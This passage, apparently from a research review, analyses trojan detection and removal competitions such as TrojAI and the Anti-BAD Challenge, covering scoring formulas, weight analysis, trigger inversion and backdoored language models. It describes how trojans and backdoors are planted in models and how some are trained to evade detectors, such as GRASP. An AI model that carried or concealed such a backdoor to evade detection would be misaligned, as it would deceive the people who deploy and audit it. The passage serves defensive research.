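ESA Sports began with 100 random candidate triggers and evolved them over 50 generations, combining good ones and adding small random changes. A smoothing filter removed noise, but it also blurred a trigger that jumped rapidly up and down, which AmbrosM and Shotte recovered almost exactly. Shotte's answers had the cleanest shapes, but most stayed within a height of 0.05, so Shotte badly underestimated the height of a taller square wave.

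All the top teams whose methods the organizers documented set a channel to zero if the model hardly responded in it. For the sine wave, leaving stray values of 0.005 in the two unaffected channels would add 0.033 to the score, three quarters of the winner's average error.

#### Where the metric falls short

A reconstruction with the right shape can score badly if it is slightly early or late. For example, a sine wave that completes five cycles in the 75 steps takes 15 steps per cycle. A reconstruction of it that is perfect except for being 2.5 steps late has the same average error as a blank answer. At three steps late, which is half an hour of telemetry, the error is larger than for a blank answer.

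Entrants could not always avoid such shifts, because the poisoned models responded in much the same way to slightly shifted triggers as to the exact ones. Kotowski and colleagues found this with a wavelet, a wave that fades out at both ends, which none of the top three teams centred perfectly. The researchers left out the triggers that would have caused the worst timing problems but included ten milder cases. They could also have scored each answer at every shift of up to about five steps and kept the lowest error, which would tolerate shifts that barely change the model's response.

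The contest had one check for false alarms. Although the organizers presented all 45 models as poisoned, model 37 had been fine-tuned only on clean data and had no trigger. The correct answer was all zeros, and 170 teams submitted it. For this model, the organizers set the range *R* to a billionth, so almost any nonzero number got the full penalty. A stray value of 0.001 throughout one channel would have added 0.011 to a team's final average, more than the 0.007 gap between first and second place. ESA Sports set its answer to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle. One clean model is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and a method that needs a person to notice a failed search may not work in an automated check.

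The organizers report that the differences among the top five teams are statistically significant. Their test treated all 6,750 numbers in the 30 triggers as separate data points, but errors within one trigger tend to occur together, so a test with one data point per trigger would more fairly judge whether AmbrosM's method is better than ESA Sports'. The organizers also note that the contest covered only one trigger length and one simple effect, and they suggest several triggers per model and limits on computing time for future editions.

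### Scoring repaired models

Organizers of a trojan removal contest know which trigger they planted, so they can test whether it still works on the repaired model without having to compare triggers. The hard part is weighing the trojan's removal against the damage to the model.

In TrojAI's October 2024 round on repairing language models, the server gave each entry a set of models without saying which had trojans. The entry returned repaired versions, and the test team measured their ASR on triggered inputs and their general knowledge on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that the program also used when accepting models. It combined the two measurements into a score called Fidelity:

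Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (MMLU after / MMLU before)

Suppose a model has an ASR of 0.98 and an MMLU score of 0.60, and a repair reduces them to 0.10 and 0.54. The repair has removed 0.88/0.98 = 90% of the trojan's effect and kept 90% of the MMLU score, so its Fidelity is 0.81. Leaving the model alone scores 0, because the ASR stays the same.

Suppose another repair destroys the model, so that it answers at random. The trojan never fires, and MMLU falls to the guessing rate of 0.25. Fidelity is 1 × 0.25/0.60 = 0.42. This is higher than the 0.40 for a repair that removes 40% of the trojan's effect and does no other damage, although nobody could use the destroyed model.

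Something similar happened on the leaderboard. The table shows four of its seven entries from late 2024, with results averaged over the models. Even with the top entry, the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time.

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| trojai-example | 0.761 | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.405 | 0.251 | 0.298 |
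| PL-GIFT | 0.583 | 0.234 | 0.224 |

The models TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU returned scored 0.251 on MMLU, almost exactly the score expected from guessing, but the entry's Fidelity was 0.298. PL-GIFT's models scored slightly below guessing on MMLU, yet its Fidelity was 0.224.

Organizers can prevent this by measuring only the knowledge above the guessing rate:

corrected Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (MMLU after − 0.25) / (MMLU before − 0.25)

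The good repair in the first example would then score 0.74, and the destroyed model would score 0. TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU's score would fall to nearly zero, and negative scores like PL-GIFT's could count as zero.

The published formula does not reproduce the leaderboard's Fidelity values from these averages. For trojai-example, apparently the organizers' sample entry, an ASR of 0.761 after repair would give a Fidelity of 0.24 even if the triggers had always worked before repair and MMLU had not fallen, but the leaderboard shows 0.455. Averaging the scores model by model would not close this gap unless the repairs had greatly improved MMLU. The leaderboard's Fidelity averages may include the clean models. The separate MMLU averages for trojaned and clean models imply that 12 of the 21 test models had trojans and nine did not. The ASR part of the formula has no clear meaning for a clean model,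 which has no planted behaviour to remove and may have an ASR of zero before repair. Organizers should score clean models on MMLU alone and report them separately.

The Anti-BAD Challenge, held for the 2026 SaTML conference, combined similar measurements differently. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* describes three tracks, on classification, multilingual models and text generation. Entrants had to neutralize backdoors in the models they received without the training data, any knowledge of the trigger or a clean model for comparison. These conditions are closer to a model buyer's than those of the other language-model contests. However, the *Starter Kit* lists only three models for each task, so the quirks of one model may heavily affect a result.

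The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) scored each task by the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation, √(utility × mitigation), as a percentage. The overall score was the plain average of six tasks. In the results announced on 18 February, AIST_ICT came first with 90.98, ahead of UNIST with 87.07 and ptrcklv with 86.76. UNIST still beat AIST_ICT on both text-generation tasks and, by 0.03 points, on one of the multilingual tasks. The other multilingual task was by far the hardest for both teams, with AIST_ICT scoring 76.21 and UNIST 68.33.

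These scores look much higher than TrojAI's, partly because of the square root. A geometric mean of 0.91 corresponds to a product of 0.83, and Fidelity is a product. For a single model, both methods would rank repairs in the same order if they used the same two measurements. The square root would also raise the score of a destroyed model, from 0.42 to 0.65 in the earlier example, so the guessing rate matters at least as much here.

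Entrants in the Anti-BAD Challenge submitted predictions for a set of test inputs, whereas TrojAI's server ran the repaired models. An Anti-BAD entrant could therefore generate the predictions with a different, clean model and appear to have removed the backdoor. The challenge collects code from its top three teams, which should let organizers detect this substitution among the winners but not lower down the leaderboard. If organizers collect the repaired models instead, they can run them on inputs that entrants never saw, including inputs with slight variations of the trigger that a narrow repair might miss.

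## How the design decided which methods won

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the Exness team came first at detecting trojans but third at locating triggers. Its detection AUC was 99.98%, against 73.7% for the best of the organizers' baselines. On the trigger track its IoU was 11.1%, while the two leading teams reached more than 28%. The two tracks used the same four kinds of network but set different tasks, and a method that suited one task did not suit the other.

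The evidence about other design choices is usually weaker, because organizers changed many things from one round to the next and only a few experiments varied one choice at a time. Many explanations of why a method won are therefore plausible but untested.

### Large labelled collections and weight analysis

Exness won the detection track mainly with weight analysis. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team calculated simple summary statistics for each layer's weights, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models on the lists. If a network has ten sets of weights and the team takes eight statistics from each, such as the mean and the largest value, its list contains 80 numbers. The challenge supplied 250 labelled networks of each kind, which is enough to fit a small model to lists of that length without much overfitting.

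The challenge also made trigger inversion difficult. Half of the trojaned networks had triggers that covered the whole image, and the organizers trained every trojaned network to ignore patterns that only resembled its trigger. Because the best baseline, Neural Cleanse, is an inversion method, the 2022 result does not show how much of Exness's lead came from the labelled collection and how much from triggers that were hard to reconstruct.

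In the final round, two teams reached an AUC of 100%, and Exness came third with 99.7%. One of the winners, IUB, ran a deep time-series classifier directly on the networks' parameters. Such a classifier treats a list of numbers as a sequence and looks for patterns of different lengths in it. In TrojAI, the team from Indiana University Bloomington used similar tools on features of the weights, including InceptionTime, which runs filters of several lengths side by side, and ROCKET, which applies random filters and passes the results to a linear classifier.

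Mazeika and colleagues found these results surprising because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels. They suggest it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. Another explanation is that the classifiers learned to recognize the organizers' procedure. The organizers fine-tuned the trojaned networks but describe no fine-tuning for the clean ones, so a detector could have picked up traces of the extra training.

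### How far a linear classifier gets

Huster and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a much simpler detector would do. They treated every weight as a feature and trained a logistic regression to separate clean from trojaned networks:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *x* is the list of a network's weights, *w* is the importance the detector gives each weight, and *b* is a constant. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture. Before training, their main version ranked the network's tensors (its separate blocks of weights) by how well each one alone distinguished trojaned from clean held-out networks. It kept the best 25 tensors, so that a huge uninformative tensor could not crowd out a small informative one, and then chose the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

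Choosing 1,000 weights out of millions requires many labelled networks, because some useless weights will look informative by chance. Suppose a network has ten million weights, all unrelated to the trojan. With 125 clean and 125 trojaned networks, the 1,000 weights that look best will have AUCs of about 0.64 or more, so a weight with a true AUC of 0.80 would stand out. With 11 clean and 12 trojaned networks, the 1,000 best-looking useless weights will have AUCs of about 0.94 or more, and on average 15 of them will separate the two groups perfectly. A weight with a true AUC of 0.80 would then be hard to pick out.

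The study also divided each tensor by the standard deviation of its values and, where networks came from a common base, subtracted the base's weights. Subtraction alone doesn't help a linear classifier, because w·(x − r) + b equals w·x plus a different constant, but it helps when combined with the division. Suppose fine-tuning moved one weight by 0.003 in a trojaned copy whose weights typically moved by 0.001, and moved the same weight by 0.010 in a clean copy whose weights typically moved by 0.010 because it was trained at a higher learning rate. The raw change is larger in the clean copy, but subtracting the base and then dividing by the typical change gives 3 for the trojaned copy and 1 for the clean one.

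The table shows the AUCs on TrojAI's leaderboard with and without subtraction. The number of labelled networks per architecture is an average.

| TrojAI round | Labelled networks per architecture | Base subtracted | Base not subtracted | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
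| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 119 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 111 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two versions of the detector ran on the same networks, so this is one of the few direct tests of a design choice. Subtracting the base raised the AUC in three of the four rounds whose networks came from public pretrained models. It made no difference for the game-playing agents, which started from random weights and so had no common base to subtract. An organizer who fine-tunes every network from one known base gives weight analysis an advantage that this comparison can measure.

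The same linear method ran on all six rounds and matched or beat the best competing entry in three of them, although those entries were generally tailored to a single round.

### Sorting the weights of unaligned networks

Huster and colleagues sorted each tensor's values by size because networks trained from different random starts order their hidden units differently. A sorted list works like a very fine set of percentiles, so the classifier can learn, for example, that the largest few weights in a layer tend to be larger in trojaned networks. Sorting discards each weight's original position.

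They tested sorting on the labelled networks from the 2022 challenge, training on 90% of them and measuring the AUC on the rest:

| 2022 networks | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformers, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

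These scores can't be compared with the official results, which came from a test set whose labels the organizers have not released. They do show that sorting made the detector useful, when without it the detector did no better than chance on two of the four groups. The perfect score without sorting on the CIFAR-100 networks doesn't fit the explanation about hidden units, and the study gives no reason for it.

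Sorting could hurt detection on fine-tuned networks. In a test on the September 2022 image networks, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. The researchers think this happens because fine-tuned networks already represent concepts in the same places, so sorting throws away useful information. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the sorted detector scored 0.99 on that round's official leaderboard, the same as the unsorted one. Sorting did not help much with the game-playing agents from August 2023 either, although they had started from random weights.

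The researchers also trained 400 small networks on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, using two kinds of trigger. With sorting, 20 labelled networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, while the method generally needed about 50 for the 2022 networks.

### Where weight analysis failed

The linear classifier's worst result came in February 2023, when TrojAI's test networks had different triggers from the training networks. The small number of labelled networks can't fully explain this, because the question-answering round had just as few per architecture and the classifier scored 0.97 there. A summary-statistics method from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) did better on the February round but still scored only 0.75.

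Mirzaei and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of detectors trained on labelled networks, which they say do well on known attacks and fail on new ones. The Fashion MNIST networks are a partial counterexample. When Huster and colleagues trained the sorted detector on networks with one kind of trigger and tested it on networks with the other, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting. Weight analysis can therefore still work when only the trigger changes. In the February 2023 round the organizers also used several datasets and architectures, so nobody can say which difference caused the failure.

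A shortage of labelled networks more clearly hurt the classifiers in TrojAI's January 2022 round. The round combined three text tasks with three architectures, so its 210 training networks left about 23 for each of the nine classifiers, and many did poorly. When the researchers added the round's 420 test networks to the training set, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout networks, and the average was 0.77. Trigger inversion had reached 0.92 on the test networks, so even about 70 labelled networks per classifier were probably too few to match it.

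In an experiment with one dataset and one type of trigger, the ICSI team's detector became less accurate as the networks grew. The team warns against reading too much into this, because larger networks also yield more features, which require more labelled examples, and trojans may be easier to see in some architectures than in others. With many features and few examples, some features can separate clean models from trojaned ones by chance. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, entrants had 12 labelled language models with about seven billion weights each. If six had trojans, about 15 million weights would separate the two groups perfectly by chance alone.

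Some forms of weight analysis need no labelled collection. A team from the University of California, San Diego, added up the weights in each row of a network's last layer, which has one row per class, and applied Dixon's Q-test, a test for a single outlier:

Q = (largest − second largest)/(largest − smallest)

If five classes have row sums of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 5.6, then Q = (5.6 − 3.1)/(5.6 − 2.8) = 0.89. This exceeds 0.71, the usual threshold for five values, so the class with 5.6 is suspicious. The test relies on a trigger that sends every input to one target label. A class-conditional trigger would leave a weaker sign, if any, so using one would remove this method's advantage. Labelled networks still help entrants set the threshold, because row sums vary naturally between architectures.

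### How strong the case for trigger inversion is

TrojAI's final report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the program's competitive rounds, especially as networks grew. Reese and colleagues support this assessment with inversion scores from 17 rounds, most with AUCs above 0.85. The report describes weight analysis as fast and efficient, and best on smaller models when a reference collection is available.

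That count overstates the success of trigger inversion, because the entries for the two rounds with game-playing agents come from a method that never reconstructs a trigger. It measures how sensitive an agent's chosen action and its estimate of future reward are to small changes in what it sees, and trains a classifier on those measurements. Estimates of future reward turn a normal agent away from lava but not a trojaned one. The detector scored 0.98 on the second of these rounds without any tuning. It may have carried over so well because the trojans in both rounds taught the agent to enter lava.

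A fairer comparison uses rounds where the report gives results from both families and describes an inversion method that fits the task. The table lists each family's best AUC in four such rounds.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

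Trigger inversion won two of the four rounds, lost one and tied one, and the gaps in the three rounds that weren't tied are too large to be chance. Weight analysis won where entrants had the most labelled networks per architecture and the networks of each architecture shared a base. It lost where labelled networks were scarce and, in February 2023, where the test triggers were new. This matches the report's verdict, but four rounds that differ in so many ways cannot prove it. The Purdue University team that had led trigger inversion in earlier image rounds is also missing from the report's September 2022 results, so 0.86 may understate what inversion could do in that round.

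In August 2022, TrojAI allowed 10 minutes per network, but existing scanners adapted to object detection took 50 hours on average. An object detector scores many candidate boxes in each picture, so a search has to consider which box to attack as well as which labels. Purdue's inversion method, ODSCAN, starts by optimizing one trigger against all the boxes at once. After a few steps, it drops the boxes whose confidence in the target label has not risen and continues with the rest. This cut the time to a few minutes per network, within TrojAI's limit.

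ODSCAN also restricts its candidate triggers to polygons, the shape TrojAI's organizers planted. Its developers argue that a real attacker would need a patch too, because a filter would have to change the whole scene. The restriction may still have made the method look more general than it is. In February 2023 it scored 0.926, 21% better than the runner-up. In August 2022 it scored 0.951 and came second to a customized version of itself. The developers think the earlier round favoured classifiers trained on labelled networks, because it used one dataset and only two architectures.

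Labelled networks can also improve trigger inversion. TopoTrigger, from a team led by SRI International, reconstructs several candidate triggers, favouring compact ones. It then trains a classifier on their shape, colour and effect to tell real triggers from accidental ones. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in labelled networks. Releasing fewer training networks hurts weight analysis most, but it also weakens inversion methods that use a trained classifier to check their triggers.

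Other detectors examine one network at a time. Reese and colleagues highlight a method that trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect network, then tests whether the students' outputs differ from the original's more than they should. It probably works because the students learn from ordinary inputs and never see the trigger, so they don't inherit the trojan. Single-network methods like this have their best chance when the organizer releases almost no labelled networks.

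### Fixed phrases in language models

In the April 2024 language-model round, Purdue's winning method, BAIT, searched for the trojan's target text rather than its trigger. BAIT appends a candidate first word of the target to a set of ordinary prompts and measures how confidently the model continues, because a trojaned model tends to complete its fixed target text whatever the prompt. It tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word, follows the most likely continuations, and drops those the model is uncertain about.

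BAIT scored an AUC of 1.00 on both versions of the round, and on the second version it did so on the first attempt, without retuning. In its developers' tests on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five adapted search methods. The round's design helped BAIT because the target was always a fixed text that the models had been trained to reproduce.

SRI's entry exploited the same habit and also scored 1.00. It gave each generated text a memorization score:

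score = P(x, y) × ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

where *x* is the start of the text and *y* the rest. The fraction equals the probability of *y* after *x*, divided by the probability of *y* on its own. Suppose a model gives "laboratory thermometer" a probability of 0.9 after "mercury" but only one in a billion elsewhere. The logarithm is then about 20.6, compared with 0 for two phrases that have nothing to do with each other.

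Later in 2024, TrojAI replaced these fixed targets with varying effects. Both methods would probably do worse on such trojans, but their results for this round don't test that.

### Comparing models that share a base

Entrants can benefit from a shared base model even if they do not have it, by comparing several poisoned copies that have different triggers. Fine-tuning changes a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment. A word whose embedding moved much further in one copy than in the others is a good candidate for part of that copy's trigger. Testing a few hundred such words is far quicker than searching the whole vocabulary.

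Organizers of any contest like the 2024 SaTML one on universal backdoors in safety-trained language models should expect entrants to compare the models with one another if they share an origin. The method is legitimate, and a real defender may sometimes have several versions of a model. But a buyer who has only one model and does not know its base can't use it, so a high score might depend on how many models the organizers released. Organizers could check this by scoring the same software twice, once with access to all the models and once with only one.

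### Trigger types and adversarial training

The other 2024 SaTML contest, which used one image classifier with 16 trojans, shows how the choice of triggers affects the ranking of inversion methods. Entrants submitted pictures of the triggers they had recovered, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Part of TrojAI's test team entered FEUD, which reconstructs a patch by gradient search, has another model describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to turn the patch and description into a more recognizable picture.

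FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. With FEUD, participants identified the four patch triggers 59% of the time on average, the four triggers that were ordinary objects 63% of the time, and the four that changed the image's style 12.5% of the time, which is the rate for guessing among eight options. Most other entries also did badly on style triggers. The test team had designed FEUD for patches, and it would probably have ranked lower in a contest with more style triggers.

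A trigger's success rate was a poor guide to how well FEUD could recover it. The fork trigger worked on 31% of images, and 85% of participants recognized the picture FEUD recovered. The apple trigger worked on 39% of images, but only 3% of participants recognized the recovered picture.

Adversarial training of the networks can help or hurt trigger inversion. Researchers at Purdue found that natural triggers, which cause false alarms, were common in networks trained without it, such as those from TrojAI's August 2020 round. Their filter, Ex-Ray, treats a recovered trigger as natural if it mostly reproduces the ordinary differences between the two classes involved. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of one scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%. Adversarial training should reduce the need for such a filter.

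Mirzaei and colleagues found that existing scanners did much worse on trojaned networks that had received adversarial training, because the signs the scanners relied on no longer reliably indicated a trojan. Their detector takes images unlike the training data and measures how easily small changes make the network confident about them. It identified 79.4% of networks correctly without clean training data and 90.7% with a small sample. An organizer who adds adversarial training to make trojans easier to tell from ordinary flaws may therefore also change which scanners work.

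Organizers could also make inversion harder on purpose. Indiana's researchers developed a training method called GRASP, which changes how a network responds around its trigger so that gradient search no longer finds it, while the attack remains effective. A population of models trained this way would presumably favour methods that analyse the weights, although the researchers did not compare these methods with inversion in a contest.

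### One method for each architecture

Most of the winning entries in 2022 used different methods for different datasets and architectures. Mazeika and colleagues say that Exness's layer statistics worked well on the digit networks and both kinds of photograph network, a list that omits the vision transformers trained on traffic signs. The linear study suggests one reason for using different methods, which is that its classifiers cannot move between architectures because the tensors have different shapes. The best way to prepare the weights also depends on how the networks were made, since sorting the weights made the detector work on some networks and harmed it on others.

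The 2022 design made it easy for entrants to specialize their detectors by dataset. All the networks for a dataset had the same architecture. The two photograph datasets shared an architecture, but their networks had 10 and 100 classes, so an entrant's software could still tell the four groups of networks apart and apply a different detector to each. The 250 labelled networks per group were enough to build all four detectors. Entrants earned no extra points for a detector that could handle an architecture it had not seen.

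When organizers pool results across architectures, detectors specialized for each architecture need to score on a common scale. Suppose half the test networks belong to each of two architectures. One detector gives its clean networks 0.1 and its trojaned networks 0.4, while the other gives 0.6 and 0.9. Each has a perfect AUC on its own group. In the pooled set, every trojaned network from the first group ranks below every clean network from the second, so a quarter of the pairs of trojaned and clean networks are in the wrong order and the AUC falls to 0.75. Winning entries evidently avoided this, but an entry could lose places through bad scaling alone. Reporting the AUC for each architecture next to the pooled figure would reveal such cases.

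SRI's team tried to build a detector that would generalize to unseen architectures. It used histograms of each layer's weights and singular values and ignored layer order, assuming that a trojan in part of a network often shows in the whole. Its AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across five rounds, and the team's entries were often not among the leaders. On the December 2022 malware round it scored 0.67, while a version that learned its features from the raw weights scored 0.80. The ICSI team scored 0.99 on the same round using summary statistics. The SRI team suggests that ignoring layer order may have been too strong an assumption, and that the histograms may have held too little information.

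A mixed population of networks doesn't guarantee a general detector, because a team can score well by building several narrow detectors and sorting the networks between them. Those detectors help a buyer only if the buyer's network belongs to a group the team prepared for. To test generality, organizers would have to include in the test an architecture that was left out of the training networks, as they might do with a type of trigger.

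Combining several teams' detectors is another way to cover a mixed population. TrojAI's test team found that ensembles drawn from different teams did better than ensembles of one team's detectors, which suggests that the teams' methods failed on different networks. The gains were less dependable on the holdout networks than on the test ones. Organizers who keep every submitted container can run this experiment after each round to see whether the leading entries are succeeding in the same way.

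## What a challenge score can and cannot show

A leaderboard ranks detectors on one set of models, and the published evidence only partly supports each of four broader conclusions that people may draw from it. These are that the winner is a good detector in general, that the models it got wrong have features that make trojans hard to find, that defenders can catch trojans designed to evade detection, and that methods shown to work on small models will also work on large language models.

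### A good score on one population

NIST warns that TrojAI's leaderboard results are "only indicative of trojan detector performance on the specific dataset". Each dataset is a population of models that one team trained with one set of tools, triggers and settings. A score measures how well a detector separates clean models from trojaned ones in that population. Detectors often did much worse when the test team ran them on models from another round.

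Even for models from the same population, the score is an average that can hide a serious weakness. In TrojAI's January 2022 round on text tasks, 25 detectors were good enough for the test team to study, with an average AUC of 0.880. They were right on only 32% of the models with a trigger type that Reese and colleagues call "NERPhrase", and on 86% of the rest. NER stands for named entity recognition, the task of picking out names in a text, so these were probably phrase triggers in networks trained for that task. The published counts imply that only about 17 of the round's 420 test models had one, too few to affect the AUC much. But an attacker who chose this type would have evaded these detectors about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, detectors in the May 2021 round were right on 47% of the models with one kind of word trigger and 90% of the rest.

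Scores on similar tasks can also differ widely. In the November 2023 round on Android malware, 20 detectors from five teams met the test team's usual thresholds for study, with an average AUC of 0.948. No detector met them in the August 2024 round on Windows malware, so the test team lowered its requirements, and five detectors from two teams qualified. Their average AUC was 0.721, and their average cross-entropy of 0.669 was barely better than giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a trojan.

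A team can do well in many rounds without having a general detector. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, which included Purdue's trigger inversion researchers, had qualifying detectors in 15 of the 16 rounds for which the final report gives such results, missing only the Windows round. The test team had lowered its requirements for two of the 15. This record is good evidence that the group could build a strong detector for most kinds of model once it had seen examples. But the group submitted new software as the tasks changed, so the record doesn't show that any one detector would have worked across the 15 rounds. Reese and colleagues say that moving to a new domain took the teams significant work, even when the underlying technique stayed roughly the same.

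The test team wanted to compare old and new detectors on the September 2022 image models, but PyTorch had changed and the old detectors could not load the new models. An organizer who plans to reuse detectors should also store model weights in a format that does not depend on the library version, or keep converting new models to the old format.

### What makes a trojan hard to find

Organizers want to know which settings make trojans hard to detect so that they can plan harder rounds and warn buyers about risky kinds of model. TrojAI's test team tried to identify these settings from the submissions it had already run. For each detector, it trained a decision tree to predict whether the detector would judge a given model correctly. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of tests on the model's settings, such as whether the poisoning rate is above some value.

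The team then used Shapley values to measure how much each setting affected the tree's predictions. For one model, the Shapley value of setting *j* is

φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here the settings become known one at a time, in some order. *S* is the set of settings known before *j*, and v(S) is the tree's average prediction given only those settings. The team averaged the absolute value of φⱼ over the models and describes the result as the average shift in detection accuracy.

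Suppose a tree predicts that a detector will be right on 95% of the models with a low poisoning rate and 79% of those with a high one. If the two groups are the same size and no other setting matters, the average prediction is 87%, so the Shapley value for poisoning rate is +8 points for each low-rate model and −8 points for each high-rate one. The reported shift is then 8 points, half the 16-point gap between the groups.

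The shift also depends on how common a setting is. In the January 2022 round, the NERPhrase trigger lowered accuracy by 54 points, but so few models had it that its shift was only 5.5 points. Training loss, a measure of how well a network fits its training data, had a similar shift of 5.2 points, although accuracy differed by only nine points between models with high and low loss. Ranking settings by shift would make the two look about equally important, but an attacker who can choose the trigger would care much more about the trigger type.

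In the February 2021 image round, the team applied this method to 14 detectors from two groups. The poisoning rate had the largest shift, at 8.4 points. The shifts for architecture and the choice of background images were only 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the team concluded that these two factors hardly mattered. The table compares this round with the September 2022 image round, in which 96 detectors from six groups qualified.

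| Factor | February 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Shift of 0.5 points | Small effect overall, large for some teams |
| Number of triggers | Shift of 8.1 points for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, with one trigger harder than two | Shift of 2 points or less |
| Number of classes | Shift of 5.4 points, with one group more sensitive to few classes and the other to many | 76% accuracy below 15 classes, 87% above |
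| Training settings | Models trained for fewer epochs were harder | Accuracy about 3 points lower at high learning rates |
| Filter triggers | Not reported | Accuracy on trojaned models over 20 points lower without one |

The results of the two rounds have little in common beyond the small overall effect of architecture. Entrants could build a separate detector for each architecture, so this small effect does not show that their detectors would work on a new one. Architecture mattered more in the August 2023 question-answering round, where detectors were right on 94% of the MobileBERT models but only 74% of the TinyRoBERTa ones.

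The results for filters show how much the difficulty of finding a trojan depends on the detectors. Colour filters can defeat trigger inversion, but in the September 2022 round, trojans triggered by filters were easier to find than those triggered by polygons or by filters applied to only part of the image. Weight analysis did best in that round, and because it does not reconstruct the trigger, filters are not especially hard for it to detect. The order might be reversed in a round where trigger inversion did best.

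#### A conflict over the poisoning rate

The final report contradicts itself on whether a high or low poisoning rate made trojans harder to find in the February 2021 round. The discussion of results says that detection became harder as more of the data carried the trigger, but the summary at the end of the same part lists lower trigger fractions among the features that detectors struggled with. The accompanying plot doesn't resolve this because, according to the test team, its Shapley and partial dependence values show the size of a change in accuracy but not its direction. Accuracy figures for low and high poisoning rates would have answered the question, but the team did not publish them for this round.

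Later rounds do not resolve the conflict either. In the September 2021 question-answering round, detectors were right on 88% of the trojaned models with fewer than 3,108 poisoned training examples and 78% of those with more. The March 2024 network-traffic round had the opposite pattern, with 62% accuracy on models with fewer than 15,000 poisoned examples and 94% on those with more. In the May 2021 text round and the August 2024 Windows round, the effect was no larger than two points. Organizers therefore cannot use this study to predict whether a low poisoning rate will make a round harder.

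#### Why the margins are too narrow

Reese and colleagues say that trojans with little poison were harder to find in the November 2023 Android round. Accuracy was 60% for models below the cut-off and 90% for the others. But only 20 of the round's 2,400 verdicts concerned models below the cut-off. Because 20 detectors each judged 120 models, those 20 verdicts must all be about the same model. The team reported a margin of 21 points either way, which is what a standard formula gives for 20 independent verdicts. That margin does not show how detectors would do on a second model with little poison.

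The same formula reproduces the margins in other rounds, so they are generally too narrow to apply to new models. In September 2022, the accuracy of 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes had a margin of 1.6 points. That margin implies about 2,800 verdicts, which 96 detectors could have produced by each judging about 29 models. If all the detectors had succeeded and failed on the same models, the margin would be about 15 points, so the real margin lies somewhere between 1.6 and 15 points.

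Some findings hold up even in that worst case. In the August 2022 object detection round, detectors were right on 94.6% of the models trained without photometric distortion, which randomly changes the brightness and colours of training images, and 79.1% of those trained with it. The counts imply about 41 models in the first group and 103 in the second. If the 70 detectors had always agreed, the 15.5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference is probably real. Organizers can easily test this finding because they choose whether to use photometric distortion.

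Many other factors in the study, such as a model's accuracy, result from training and are not set directly by organizers. A trojan that is difficult to plant may make the model less accurate and also change the traces the trojan leaves in the weights. A correlation between accuracy and detection would then reflect the difficulty of planting the trojan, and an organizer who trained more accurate models might see no change in detection. The test team says it could not draw definitive conclusions because it could not control these factors.

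The team judged each tree by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and treated scores of about 95% or more as grounds for relative confidence. But if a detector is right on 85% of models and F1 treats correct verdicts as the positive class, a tree that always predicts a correct verdict has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.92. The September 2022 trees scored 0.97 with detectors of roughly that accuracy. The team also let the trees grow to any depth, which makes it easy for them to overfit the models they were trained on. A fairer check would compare each tree with the rule of always predicting a correct verdict, using models that the tree was not trained on.

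#### A second analysis

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for the same kinds of effect with Tetrad, a program that uses correlations to draw a graph of possible causes. The laboratory specified which variables could come first, since a detector's score cannot affect a model's training. It analyzed only the trojaned models, using the best entry's scores and the combined scores of several teams' best entries.

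For February 2021, this analysis and the decision trees both indicated that models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one. Both used entries from the same leaderboard on the same models, so their agreement is only modest support. The finding is plausible, because a second trigger gives a detector another chance to find something.

The two analyses gave different results for adversarial training. Tetrad linked it to the best entry's performance in both the February 2021 image round and the April 2021 sentiment round, but in the decision trees the adversarial training method mattered little in April. For February, the laboratory divided the number of adversarial training iterations into three levels, and trojans at the middle level were slightly easier to detect than those at either end. This could be a real effect or chance. An earlier version of the test team's study,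 based on correlated groups of settings, also produced findings that the team could not reproduce with decision trees.

The study is most useful for choosing what to test next. An organizer could take a factor such as photometric distortion, train two groups of models that differ only in that setting, and run the stored detectors on both. The test team wrote software for training extra models to fill gaps in a population, but says the computation required remained an obstacle.

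### Trojans that evade known detectors

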